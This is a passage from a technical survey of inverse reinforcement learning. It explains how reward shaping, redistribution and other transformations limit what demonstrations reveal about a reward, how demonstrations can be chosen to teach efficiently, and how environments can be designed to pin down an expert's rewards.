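Ng and colleagues show that, if nothing more is known about the decision process, shaping and positive scaling are the only changes of their kind that are guaranteed not to lead to suboptimal policies. According to *Reward Shaping*, their proof assumed that the transition model was complete, and later work needed weaker assumptions. That later work, *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022), interprets the shaping term as a gradient of Φ and gives a rule for choosing a single reward from each family of rewards that differ only by shaping.

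Shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor, but only if the observer lets the reward depend on the next state. Averaging over next states gives a state-action reward by adding γΣP(s′|s,a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to r(s,a). The added term depends on the transition model. If the supply of spare parts ends and a repair leaves a worn machine worn, the original owner stops repairing, since running the machine earns 2 per day and repairing it earns nothing. An observer who had recorded a reward of 6 only for repairs that produce a good machine would predict this, but one who had recorded 6 for every repair would expect the owner to keep repairing.

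### Redistribution over next states

Rewards can also move between the possible outcomes of an action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines redistribution over next states as any change that leaves the expected reward of each action the same. In the table, the original owner earns 10 for running a good machine whatever happens to it. After the redistribution, the owner earns 20 if the machine stays good and nothing if it becomes worn. The expected reward is still 10, so every action value stays the same. The reward for an impossible transition, such as a worn machine becoming good while it runs, can be any number.

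Skalse and colleagues prove that even an observer who knew every action value exactly could not narrow the reward down any further. The ambiguity is harmless until the transition probabilities change. If a better machine stays good with probability 0.9, the redistributed reward averages 18, while the original still averages 10.

The error can be arbitrarily large. A reward of −40 when the machine stays good and 60 when it becomes worn also averages 10 in the old factory, but it averages −30 with the better machine. More generally, the two unknown rewards must match two averages, one for each set of probabilities. If the two sets differ, then for any chosen second average, some pair of rewards produces both averages. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of next states, and simultaneously for all the actions whose probabilities have changed.

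None of this is possible if the reward does not depend on the next state. Averaging over next states turns any R(s,a,s′) into an r(s,a) with the same values, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this holds for only one transition model. They therefore use R(s,a,s′), whereas Ng and Russell assumed state rewards and Cao and colleagues assumed state-action rewards. Results from these papers can differ for that reason alone.

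### What the complete set of optimal actions determines

Shaping and redistribution leave the gaps as they were, but behaviour in a single environment reveals only which gaps are zero. Skalse and colleagues therefore define a broader class, the optimality-preserving transformations. A new reward R₂ belongs to this class if some function Ψ of states satisfies

Σ P(s′|s,a) [ R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

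with equality exactly when a was optimal under the old reward. The last column of the table is an example in which Ψ equals the old values, 16 and 8. The gap for repairing a good machine falls from 8 to 1, and the gap for running a worn one rises from 2 to 100. The owner now loses very little by repairing a good machine and a great deal by running a worn one, but the same two actions are optimal. No combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution could produce this reward, since one gap has shrunk and the other has grown.

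Skalse and colleagues prove that the complete set of optimal actions determines the reward up to these transformations and no further. The proof follows the same steps as for the value-and-gap form, with Ψ as the optimal value under the new reward, but the observer now also knows that the gap is strictly positive, not just nonnegative, for every action outside the optimal set.

This theorem also shows that the remaining ambiguity does not matter if the aim is only to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. The complete set of optimal actions narrows the reward down to the functions that make exactly those actions optimal, and any of these functions yields an optimal policy.

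### Why ties matter

The theorem requires the observer to know every optimal action in each state, not just one. An expert can provide this information by taking each optimal action with positive probability. Skalse and colleagues call such a policy maximally supportive. An expert who always chooses the same one of two equally good actions doesn't reveal that the other is also optimal.

Suppose an observer knows all the factory owner's rewards except the one for running a worn machine, and sees the owner repair worn machines. What the observer can infer depends on what they know about the alternative:

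- If running the machine might be equally good, its reward is at most 4.
- If repairing is known to be the only optimal action, the reward for running is below 4.
- If both actions are known to be optimal, the reward for running is exactly 4.

Knowing that there is a tie narrows the half-space to its boundary. Knowing that there is no tie removes only the boundary, but every constant reward lies on it, so an observer who knows that even one action is suboptimal can rule out all constant rewards.

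Ties between optimal actions could also have helped in Amin and Singh's first maze. Suppose that two equally short routes lead from some square to x and only one of them passes through y. Both routes are optimal if x is the only square with a reward, but only the route through y is optimal if y has a reward too. An observer who knew all the optimal actions could therefore have told the two explanations apart without moving any walls, so part of the experimental ambiguity in the example comes from seeing only one action in each square.

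If actions missing from the demonstrations may also be optimal, the possible rewards no longer fall into separate groups. Suppose one owner's only optimal policy is to repair worn machines and another's is never to repair them. An indifferent owner could share a policy with either of them, but no policy is optimal for both of the first two. "Could have produced the same policy" is therefore not an equivalence relation, which is why Skalse and colleagues find this case hard to analyse in their framework.

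They acknowledge that a maximally supportive expert is a strong assumption, but argue that wrongly making it does little harm if the observer only wants a good policy. In the Near-or-Far example, if the rewards are 1 in Near, 0 in Detour and 10/9 in Far, both routes are worth the same. An observer who sees the expert go to Near and wrongly concludes that the other route is worse will exclude the true reward. Going to Near is still optimal under any reward the observer chooses instead, and it is also optimal under the true reward. The remaining rewards also include some that are arbitrarily close to the true one.

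A second assumption is that the expert's choice among tied actions depends only on which actions are optimal. Without this assumption, an expert could in principle encode the entire reward function in the decimal digits of the probability of choosing one tied action over another.

### What the assumption of state rewards adds

After shaping, a state reward usually no longer depends only on the current state, because the term γΦ(s′) depends on where the agent goes next. An observer who knows the environment can average this term over next states, but the result is still a state reward only if, in each state, all actions lead to the same expected potential.

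In the Near-or-Far example, this requires Φ(Near) = Φ(Detour), since Start is the only state with a real choice. Some shaping is still possible. For example, if Φ is 1 in Far and 0 elsewhere, the reward in Detour rises by 0.9 and the reward in Far falls by 0.1. Rewards of 1 in Near, 0 in Detour and 1.1 in Far become 1, 0.9 and 1, and going to Detour is still worth 9.9. In the factory example, running a good machine leads to each of the two states half the time and repairing it keeps it good, so the two states must have equal potentials.

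If the shaped reward has to remain a state reward in every environment, the potential must be constant, because for any two states, some environment offers a choice between them. A constant potential k adds γk − k to every reward, which is the constant shift from the beginning of the section. This is why state rewards have so little representational ambiguity.

By contrast, with state-action rewards and a known environment, every potential is allowed because the reward can vary with the action. Skalse and colleagues point out that restricting the form of the reward can only reduce the ambiguity. However, the restriction is an assumption about the expert and may be false.

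In the factory, only constant state rewards fit the owner's behaviour, which gives the observer some warning that the assumption of state rewards is false. But in the Near-or-Far example, if the expert avoids Detour only because of the action of setting out for it, no observation will contradict this assumption.

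## Which inequalities a trajectory reveals, and how few are needed

So far the observer has known what the expert does in every state, but more often the observer has only a trajectory. Amin and Singh treat a trajectory as a partial policy that fixes the action in each visited state and leaves the others open. They count a reward as feasible if at least one way of filling in the missing actions gives a policy that is optimal under that reward. They write K(E,T) for the set of feasible rewards given environment E and trajectory T.

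### Unvisited states

The Ng–Russell theorem describes the cone of feasible rewards for each way of completing the policy. K(E,T) is the union of these cones, and its shape can be more complicated than that of a single cone.

For example, suppose an agent at Start can go to Home and stay there forever. It can also go to Fork and from there to either Left or Right, where it stays forever. As in the Near-or-Far example, γ is 0.9. The recording stops when the expert reaches Fork. Going there was optimal if

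R(Fork) + 9 × (the larger of R(Left) and R(Right)) ≥ 10 R(Home).

Let Home and Fork each have a reward of 1. Rewards of 1.2 at Left and 0 at Right fit the recording, because the expert may have been on the way to Left, and so do rewards of 0 at Left and 1.2 at Right. The midpoint of these two solutions, 0.6 at both, does not fit, because going to Fork is then worth 1 + 5.4 = 6.4 and going to Home is worth 10. No list of linear inequalities can describe the set of rewards that fit, because the midpoint of two solutions to linear inequalities is always a solution.

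The difficulty disappears if the recording continues until the expert has settled at Left. The observer then has two ordinary inequalities, R(Left) ≥ R(Right) and R(Fork) + 9 R(Left) ≥ 10 R(Home).

This works in general if every state that could follow a recorded action is also in the record, along with the expert's action there. A reward R is then feasible exactly when some list of numbers V satisfies

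V(s) ≥ R(s) + γP_{s,a}V for every state s and action a,

with equality for every recorded pair of a state and an action. These are the linear conditions of the value-and-gap form, except that the gap has to be zero only for recorded choices.

If R is feasible, V* satisfies all the conditions. Conversely, suppose V satisfies all the conditions. The inequalities make V at least as large as V* in every state. The equalities make V equal to the recorded behaviour's return from each recorded state, since that behaviour never leaves those states. No behaviour has a return greater than V*, so V equals V* in the recorded states, and the recorded actions are optimal.

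If the recording stops at Fork, this argument fails. V(Fork) can then be arbitrarily large, so going to Fork looks optimal under every reward. A program that checked only these conditions would accept a reward of 1 at Home and 0 everywhere else. A single recording can have the same problem when transitions are random. For example, running a good machine can leave it good or worn, so the observer has to see what the factory owner does after each outcome.

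Unvisited states on a path the expert did not take are much less of a problem. Suppose that in the Near-or-Far example, an agent at Detour could go to either Far or another state, Side, and stay there. An expert who goes to Near has passed up both, so 10 R(Near) is at least R(Detour) + 9 R(Far) and also at least R(Detour) + 9 R(Side). The number of possible plans grows very quickly if the untaken path has many branches, but V still has only one number per state. The observer does not learn whether the expert prefers Far or Side, which a full policy would show.

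### Rewards built from features

If every state has its own unknown reward, an observer must see many choices to learn much. Most researchers therefore assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state, such as the type of ground, and w lists their unknown weights. A choice in one place then provides information about every place with the same features.

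Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write μ(s,a) for the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the expert's policy afterwards. The value of the action is w·μ(s,a). If the expert chose a and rejected b, then

w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0,

which is a half-space of possible weights.

Their example is a grid with two rows of three squares. The top left square is the exit, where the task ends, and the top middle square is grey. All the others, including the exit, are white. The agent can move in four directions, and moving into a wall leaves it where it is. The expert heads for the exit but avoids the grey square, even from the top right corner, where this means four moves instead of two. With γ = 0.9, the expert rejects three actions in each of the five squares before the exit, which gives 15 inequalities:

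| Inequality | Rejected actions that imply it |
|---|---|
| w_white ≤ 0 | 12 moves that delay the exit |
| 0.1 w_white ≥ w_grey | moving into the wall from the grey square |
| w_white ≥ w_grey | entering the grey square from the bottom middle |
| 2.539 w_white ≥ w_grey | entering the grey square from the top right |

The last line comes from comparing the two routes from the top right corner. The long route passes through five white squares and the short one through white, grey and white. Cancelling the terms both routes share and dividing by γ gives (1 + γ² + γ³) w_white ≥ w_grey.

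Two of the 15 inequalities imply all the others. If white squares have a weight of −1, the three inequalities about grey require its weight to be at most −0.1, −1 and −2.539, and the last requirement implies the other two. The whole policy therefore constrains the weights only by w_white ≤ 0 and 2.539 w_white ≥ w_grey.

Equal negative weights for the two colours violate these inequalities, because an agent with these weights would take the short route. The reward is not constant even though the weights are equal, because the agent collects nothing after the exit.

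An inequality is redundant if dropping it does not enlarge the feasible set. Brown and Niekum first delete exact copies, then test each remaining inequality in turn with a linear program. The program finds the lowest value the inequality's left side can take while the others hold. If that value is at least zero, the others imply the inequality, so it can be removed.

With two features, at most two inequalities are needed, because a wedge in a plane has only two edges. The exception is when the feasible set has collapsed to a line or a point. With three features, there is no fixed limit. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three features and n − 1 states, in which a teacher has to show the correct action in about half of them. The learner in that paper copies actions and does not infer a reward, but its inequalities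 have the same geometry.

They also give an example where almost every state is redundant. A board has six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The player should pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if there is a tie. There are 15,624 possible boards, and two are enough to teach the rule to a learner who scores each slot by its position and its number of edges. On one board, the best diamond is in the leftmost slot and a diamond with one edge fewer is in the rightmost, so one edge must be worth more than five positions. The other board has a tie, which shows that positions further right are better.

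### Choosing what to demonstrate

In the grid, a demonstration from the top right corner provides both necessary inequalities, so it is as informative as the full policy. A demonstration from the bottom right shows only that w_white ≤ 0 and w_white ≥ w_grey. It leaves 12.5 per cent of all directions in the plane of weights feasible, while the first leaves 6 per cent. A learner who saw only the second demonstration might give both colours a weight of −1 and cut through the grey square when starting from the top right.

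Machine teaching studies how a teacher who already knows the answer can convey it with as few examples as possible. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) applied it to inverse reinforcement learning. The paper's algorithm repeatedly adds the demonstration that most reduces the volume of the set of feasible weights, which it estimates by sampling weights at random and counting how many still fit the demonstrations.

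Cakmak and Lopes tested the algorithm on four navigation tasks with three features. To do as well as a learner taught by the algorithm, a learner who saw optimal behaviour from random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations on two of the tasks and about eight times as many on the other two. The algorithm tended to start its demonstrations where two routes were almost equally good. A near-tie is informative because the boundary of its half-space passes close to the true weights, whereas a choice between a very good route and a very bad one rules out only weights that are far from the truth. Cakmak and Lopes also explained this idea to human teachers and found that it improved the teachers' choice of examples.

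Volume is a poor guide if a teacher shows two equally good actions in the same state. The resulting equation restricts the weights to a flat slice with zero volume, so the algorithm stops as if the learner knew everything, even though the slice may contain very different weights. Random sampling also becomes unreliable when there are many features.

Brown and Niekum avoid measuring volume. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works as follows:

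1. Compute the expert's optimal policy and the expected feature totals μ(s,a).
2. List the half-spaces implied by the policy and discard the redundant ones.
3. Generate a candidate demonstration from each possible starting state and note which of the remaining half-spaces it provides.
4. Choose the demonstration that provides the most half-spaces not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

One experiment compared SCOT with the volume method on 20 random grids of 81 squares, each with eight features. Each demonstration was the expert's action in a single square. A learner then inferred the most likely reward and computed a policy from it.

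| Method | Actions shown | Squares where the learner chose wrongly | Seconds to select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Random squares | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 |
| SCOT, redundant half-spaces kept | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 |

The volume method stopped too early. SCOT showed about as many actions as random selection, but the learner made far fewer mistakes with SCOT. Keeping the redundant half-spaces almost quadrupled the number of actions and barely improved the result. The learner could therefore recover nearly the whole policy from about 17 well-chosen squares out of 81.

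SCOT may still choose more demonstrations than necessary, because picking the best one at each step does not always give the smallest set. Brown and Niekum put its guarantee at a factor of 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, but that factor applies to covering as much as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. When the aim is to cover everything, the known guarantee is weaker, and the number of demonstrations can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of how many half-spaces one demonstration provides. Bharti and colleagues use this logarithmic guarantee for their learner. They also prove that finding the minimum is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every case is very unlikely to exist.

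SCOT can also credit a demonstration with more than a learner can infer from its single actions. Suppose that in the Fork example Home, Fork and Right are white and Left is grey, and the expert goes to Fork and then Left. SCOT computes the half-spaces from the expert's whole policy, so it counts the step to Fork as proof that grey is at least as good as white and treats the step to Left as redundant. But a learner who sees only the step to Fork cannot rule out a preference for white, because going on to Right would provide only white squares, just as Home does. Showing the trajectory until the expert settles removes this discrepancy.

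A teacher's selection is also a useful benchmark for learners who choose their own questions. On 100 random grids, Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with three ways for a learner to decide where to ask for a demonstration. Asking where the learner was least sure of the expert's action did no better in the end than asking at random. Asking where a mistake might lose the most reward came close to SCOT, even though the learner did not know the reward function.

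### Demonstrations and other kinds of feedback

One demonstration can provide many inequalities, because it implies a comparison with every action rejected along the way. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations with feedback that provides one inequality at a time, such as a person's preference between two trajectories. With five pieces of feedback in a small grid, demonstrations left the smallest set of feasible weights.

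With unlimited feedback, preferences between trajectories left the smallest set of possible reward functions. Demonstrations show how the best behaviour from a given starting point compares with its alternatives, but never how two inferior alternatives compare with each other, or how two trajectories with different starting points compare. In the Near-or-Far example, no demonstration can show whether R(Near) is greater than R(Far). A person could settle this by saying whether they would rather stay in Near forever or in Far forever.

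Larian and colleagues also extended SCOT to let the teacher choose among environments as well as demonstrations. They generated 50 grids with the same feature weights and kept ten of them for testing. The selected demonstrations came from about four grids on average, and the learner's policies were optimal in all the test grids. With the same number of randomly chosen demonstrations, the learner's policies were clearly worse.

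### Teaching people what a robot will do

The same methods can help a person predict a robot's behavior. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) uses a delivery robot for which crossing mud costs as much as three actions. When the robot takes a two-action detour around mud, an observer can infer that mud costs at least twice as much as an action. The teacher then gives a demonstration in which the robot drives through mud because the detour would be too long, which puts an upper limit on the cost.

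People do not always draw these conclusions, and they forget some of those they do. Lee and colleagues therefore represent a person's beliefs by a large sample of possible weights. A demonstration makes weights that violate its inequality less likely without ruling them out, and the reduction is larger for weights further from the boundary. The teacher also asks the person to predict the robot's route, and uses any mistake to update the sample.

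In a study with 206 participants, one group saw only demonstrations selected in advance. A second group also took tests, and received further demonstrations and tests when they made mistakes. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same for both groups. On new routes, the second group's predictions lost 43 per cent less reward relative to the robot's best route, with most of the difference coming from the harder of the two tasks. A third group took tests and saw the correct answers but received no extra help, and did not differ significantly from either of the others. People evidently need to find out which inequalities they have misunderstood, even when the inequalities are well chosen.

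In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) asked some participants to explain their predictions and others to both explain their predictions and correct a robot's mistakes. With only 39 participants, neither exercise had a significant effect on performance. Of the 25 people who gave explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about the costs and rewards of different features, as inverse reinforcement learning assumes. One thought that a detour to a charging station would cost more than it gained. Only two mainly copied what they had seen. Those who reasoned about costs and rewards generally predicted the robot's behavior better, but the other groups were too small for a firm comparison.

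### Demonstrators who want to inform

If a teacher chooses only where a demonstration starts and behaves optimally from there, every inequality still holds, and the choice of starting point can provide further information. In the grid with the grey square, an informative teacher whose policy always avoids grey would start at the top right. If the teacher starts at the bottom right, a learner might infer that the teacher would cut through the grey square from the top right. The inequalities do not imply this, and it may be wrong if the teacher picked the starting point at random.

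Brown and Niekum built a learner that uses this reasoning. For each possible reward, it measures how well the demonstrations fit that reward and how close they are to the ones SCOT would have chosen to teach that reward. In a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than one that considered only whether the behaviour was optimal. However, the test favoured this learner because SCOT had selected the demonstrations.

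The inequalities can be false if the teacher does not act optimally. Brown and Niekum cite an experiment by Ho and colleagues (2016) in which people behaved differently when teaching a task than when simply doing it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) models teaching as a game between two cooperating players. The demonstrator also cares about what the learner will do later, so giving up some reward during the demonstration can be worthwhile.

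With the earlier Near-or-Far rewards of 1 in Near, 0 in Detour and 1.1 in Far, going to Near is optimal, with a return of 10 compared with 9.9 for going to Far. But if the learner will later work somewhere with a direct road to Far, the teacher may go to Far to show that it is valuable. A learner who assumed this was optimal would infer that R(Detour) + 9 R(Far) ≥ 10 R(Near), and would exclude the true reward.

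The correct inequality includes the benefit of teaching, B:

R(Detour) + 9 R(Far) + B ≥ 10 R(Near).

Any B of at least 0.1 explains the teacher's choice, so the demonstration rules out nothing unless the observer knows an upper limit for B. With a known limit, the boundary of the half-space moves outward by that amount and the true reward stays inside.

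## Environments designed to isolate one comparison

In the Near-or-Far example, the expert's choice compares the reward of one state with a weighted average of two others, and the weights depend on γ. An experimenter who can redesign the environment can set up simpler choices. Amin and Singh consider an "omnipotent" experimenter, who can choose any transition model for a fixed set of d states, see the expert's whole policy, and then try another. The expert's state reward R(s) never changes, and the expert acts optimally every time.

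The algorithm uses only two distinct actions. If the expert has more than two actions, the experimenter makes the extra ones duplicates of these two. Each state then contributes one inequality, and the experimenter chooses the transition probabilities to control which rewards that inequality compares.

### Stage one: finding the best and worst states

The experimenter first divides the states into pairs. In every state, one action is to stay there and the other is to swap to the other member of the pair. For a pair x and y, the values differ by

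V(x) − V(y) = R(x) − R(y) + γ [ V(next state from x) − V(next state from y) ].

If the expert stays at x and swaps from y, both next states are x. The bracket is then zero, so the difference in values equals the difference in rewards. Staying at x is optimal only if V(x) ≥ V(y), so the observer learns that R(x) ≥ R(y). If the expert swaps from x and stays at y, the same argument gives R(y) ≥ R(x).

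An expert who stays in both states, or swaps from both, must value them equally. The bracket is also zero, so the rewards are equal. Since γ appears only in front of the bracket, the comparison holds for any discount factor.

One experiment compares d/2 pairs of states at once. The experimenter then pairs the winners with each other, as in a knockout tournament, and after about log₂ d rounds the remaining state has a reward at least as high as any other. Amin and Singh find the worst state with a second tournament of the same kind, but the two tournaments can share experiments. The losers of the first round include a worst state, so from the second round on, the experimenter can pair winners with winners and losers with losers in the same environment.

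### Stage two: locating the other rewards

Next, the experimenter makes the best and worst states absorbing, which means that the agent can never leave them. In every other state s, the expert can either stay or take a gamble. The gamble leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Let M be the average reward per step after the gamble:

M = α R_min + (1 − α) R_max.

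Staying at s forever is worth R(s) + γR(s)/(1 − γ), and gambling at once is worth R(s) + γM/(1 − γ), so staying is optimal exactly when R(s) ≥ M. A similar calculation, comparing gambling at once with waiting one step first, shows that gambling at once is optimal exactly when M ≥ R(s).

The discount factor doesn't affect the comparison because each option has a constant expected reward from the next step onward, so discounting multiplies both rewards by γ/(1 − γ). In the Near-or-Far example, γ mattered because the agent had to spend one step in Detour before reaching Far.

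If we set the worst reward to 0 and the best to 1, the gamble is worth 1 − α. The expert stays only if R(s) is at least 1 − α and gambles only if R(s) is at most 1 − α. The experimenter can therefore locate R(s) by binary search, choosing α each time so that the gamble is worth the midpoint of the remaining interval.

### A run with eight states

Let states A to H have true rewards 5, 9, 2, 6, 12, 3, 8 and 11. In the first experiment, the experimenter pairs A with B, C with D, E with F, and G with H, and the winners are B, D, E and H. In the second, B beats D and E beats H, while among the losers C is worse than A and F is worse than G. In the third, E beats B and C is worse than F. E is therefore the best state and C the worst.

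Three more experiments narrow down the other six rewards. Each cell in the middle columns shows the value of the gamble and what the expert does.

| State | True reward | Reward on the 0–1 scale | Experiment 4 | Experiment 5 | Experiment 6 | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.3 | 0.5, gambles | 0.25, stays | 0.375, gambles | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| B | 9 | 0.7 | 0.5, stays | 0.75, gambles | 0.625, stays | 0.625 to 0.75 |
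| D | 6 | 0.4 | 0.5, gambles | 0.25, stays | 0.375, stays | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| F | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5, gambles | 0.25, gambles | 0.125, gambles | 0 to 0.125 |
| G | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5, stays | 0.75, gambles | 0.625, gambles | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| H | 11 | 0.9 | 0.5, stays | 0.75, stays | 0.875, stays | 0.875 to 1 |

The midpoint of each interval is now within 1/16 of the true position, and four more experiments would reduce the maximum error to 1/256. No experiment can show that the rewards of C and E are 2 and 12.

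### Counting the experiments

The experimenter can set a separate α for each state, so all d − 2 binary searches run at the same time. After k experiments, every interval has width 2⁻ᵏ. Reducing the error to ε takes about log₂(1/ε) experiments, however many states there are. Stage one takes at most about 2 log₂ d experiments, so the total is O(log d + log(1/ε)) = O(log(d/ε)).

For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, ten experiments are enough for the combined tournament and six for the binary search.

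No other strategy with two actions could do much better in stage two. A policy picks one of two actions in each of the d states, so k experiments have at most 2^(dk) possible outcomes. To locate d − 2 rewards to within ε, the experimenter must distinguish at least (1/(2ε))^(d−2) cases. For large d, k must therefore be at least about log₂(1/(2ε)).

These figures count environments and assume that the observer sees the expert's full policy in each one. An observer who sees only trajectories would need many more demonstrations. In stage two, the expert either stays in the starting state or moves to a state that it can't leave, so each trajectory reveals the comparison for only one state. With 1,000 states, the six binary-search experiments would require almost 6,000 trajectories.

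### The same gamble in decision theory

Stage two uses a method from decision theory for measuring preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* attributes it to Ramsey (1926) and later to von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944). In its example, someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The ranking alone doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. But if the person is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

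Like state rewards, the resulting utilities are unique only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. They also can't be compared between people. Two people may both give Bangkok a utility of ¾, even though one loves Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern looked for the lottery that makes a person exactly indifferent. An expert's action shows only which option the expert prefers, so Amin and Singh need a binary search to approach the point of indifference. Their expert also chooses between streams of reward over time, and the simple comparison works only because each stream's expected reward stays constant.

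### Proving which state rewards are equivalent

Amin and Singh use similar environments to prove that two state rewards are behaviourally equivalent in every environment only if they differ by a positive scale factor and an added constant. They first rescale each non-constant reward to run from 0 to 1, then show that if the rescaled rewards R and R′ differ in any state, some environment with two actions distinguishes them.

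In these environments, each action has the same effect wherever the agent takes it. Today's choice therefore never limits tomorrow's options, and the expert simply prefers the action whose next state has the higher expected reward. There are three cases:

- If some state x has the lowest reward under R but not under R′, the experimenter chooses a state y that has the lowest reward under R′. One action leads to x and the other to y. Under R′, going to x is the only optimal choice. Under R, going to x is at best tied with going to y, and if they tie, every policy is optimal.
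- If the two rewards have different best states, the same kind of environment separates them.
- If the best and worst states are the same but R(x) < R′(x) for some other state x, the experimenter chooses a number p between these two rewards. One action leads to x, and the other leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. An expert with reward R always gambles, and one with reward R′ always goes to x.

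For example, the rewards (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) and (0, ½, ⅔, 1) differ only in the second state. An expert with the first reward would rather take a 0.4 chance of the best state than go to the second state, and an expert with the other reward would not.

A constant reward is even easier to separate from a non-constant one. One environment is therefore enough for the proof to separate any two rewards that are not equivalent, but the experimenter has to know both to design it. The algorithm needs a series of environments because the experimenter starts without knowing the reward.

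### A limited choice of environments

Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to assume that a learner can influence an environment arbitrarily, so they also consider an experimenter who must choose from a given collection of environments. Each experiment rules out some rewards, and the experimenter tries to eliminate as much of the feasible reward set's volume as possible in a small number of experiments.

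Under their greedy rule, the experimenter plans one experiment ahead. For each available environment, the experimenter calculates how much volume would be eliminated by observing each policy the expert might follow there, then chooses the environment that would eliminate the most in the worst case.

Amin and Singh prove that if the best possible strategy can guarantee to eliminate a volume W with n experiments, the greedy rule eliminates at least W − ε with n ln(W/ε) experiments. For example, if five experiments are enough for the best strategy to eliminate W, about 23 are enough for the greedy rule to eliminate at least 99 per cent of it.

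The proof relies on diminishing returns. An experiment never eliminates more volume later than it would now, because experiments run in the meantime may already have ruled out some of the same rewards. Amin and Singh use this to show that while the total eliminated is below W, some environment is guaranteed to eliminate at least 1/n of the shortfall. After B greedy steps, the shortfall is at most W(1 − 1/n)^B, which is less than We^(−B/n).

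The test of the rule used a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. The discount factor was 0.8. In each round, the program compared ten randomly generated mazes. It estimated the volumes from 1,000 sampled rewards because exact volumes are too hard to compute here. The error in the table is the largest error in the estimated reward of any square.

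| Method | Mazes observed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | above 5 |
| Best non-adaptive method | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy rule | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy rule | 25 | 0.27 |

An observer who found the large reward but missed all five small ones would have an error of exactly 1. The non-adaptive method, which drew its mazes at random, had barely improved on this after 25 mazes, and its error had stopped falling. Amin and Singh suggest that typical random mazes had by then provided all the information they could. The greedy rule's error of 0.27 was small enough to distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 0.

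### Choosing environments by the cost of a mistake

Some of the remaining volume may not matter for behaviour. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is wasteful to learn the rewards of states that no optimal policy would visit. They represent the learner's uncertainty as a probability distribution over rewards. For each available environment, they calculate the smallest expected loss that any policy can achieve under this distribution. The learner then asks for a demonstration in the environment where this loss is largest.

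In the Near-or-Far example, suppose the learner has narrowed the rewards down to two equally likely ones. Both are 1 in Near and 0 in Start and Detour, but in Far one is 1.1 and the other is 0. In the original environment, going to Near is optimal under both rewards, so the expected loss is zero. If the experimenter adds a direct road from Start to Far, going to Near is worth 9 and going to Far is worth either 9.9 or 0. The learner's best choice is then Near, with an expected loss of 0.45. The environment with the new road is therefore the better one for a demonstration.

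If the two possible rewards in Far were 1.1 and 1.05, both experts would take the new road and the expected loss would be zero. The learner would not need to find out which reward was right, unless the difference affected the optimal policy in another available environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that once the largest expected loss is zero, the learner's average reward leads to an optimal policy in every available environment.

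One experiment used a maze with three goal squares and several squares of lava. An expert in a fixed maze always walks to the nearest goal, so the demonstrations never reveal the other two. When the learner could move the obstacles, it located all three goals and most of the lava after two trajectories in each of three mazes. With randomly generated mazes, it missed some of the goals.

The results on continuous control tasks were less clear. The learner saw 50 trajectories in each task, and the table shows its performance in environments where it had never seen the expert. A score of 100 matches the expert and 0 matches a random policy. The last three tasks involve simulated bodies, and the environments differ in gravity and body features.

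| | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward learned in random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copy of the expert's behaviour | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Choosing the environments helped in the maze and in Swimmer. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, seeing several environments helped, but random ones worked as well as chosen ones. In Swimmer, copying the expert's behaviour worked better than any learned reward, so the changes to the environment evidently did not require different behaviour.

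Other work chooses environments by measuring information directly. *AMBER* (Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, 2024) chooses environments that maximise entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) chooses the setup that should most reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. Its method can choose transition models, but its experiments vary only the starting state.

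Those experiments also show that unpredictable behaviour is not always informative. One earlier rule starts each demonstration where the expert's actions should be hardest to predict. The test grid contained a "jail" square that the agent could never leave. All actions are equally good there, so the expert's actions are completely unpredictable. The rule therefore started every demonstration in the jail, and those demonstrations gave no information about the rewards in question.

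### Guarantees for a fixed list of environments

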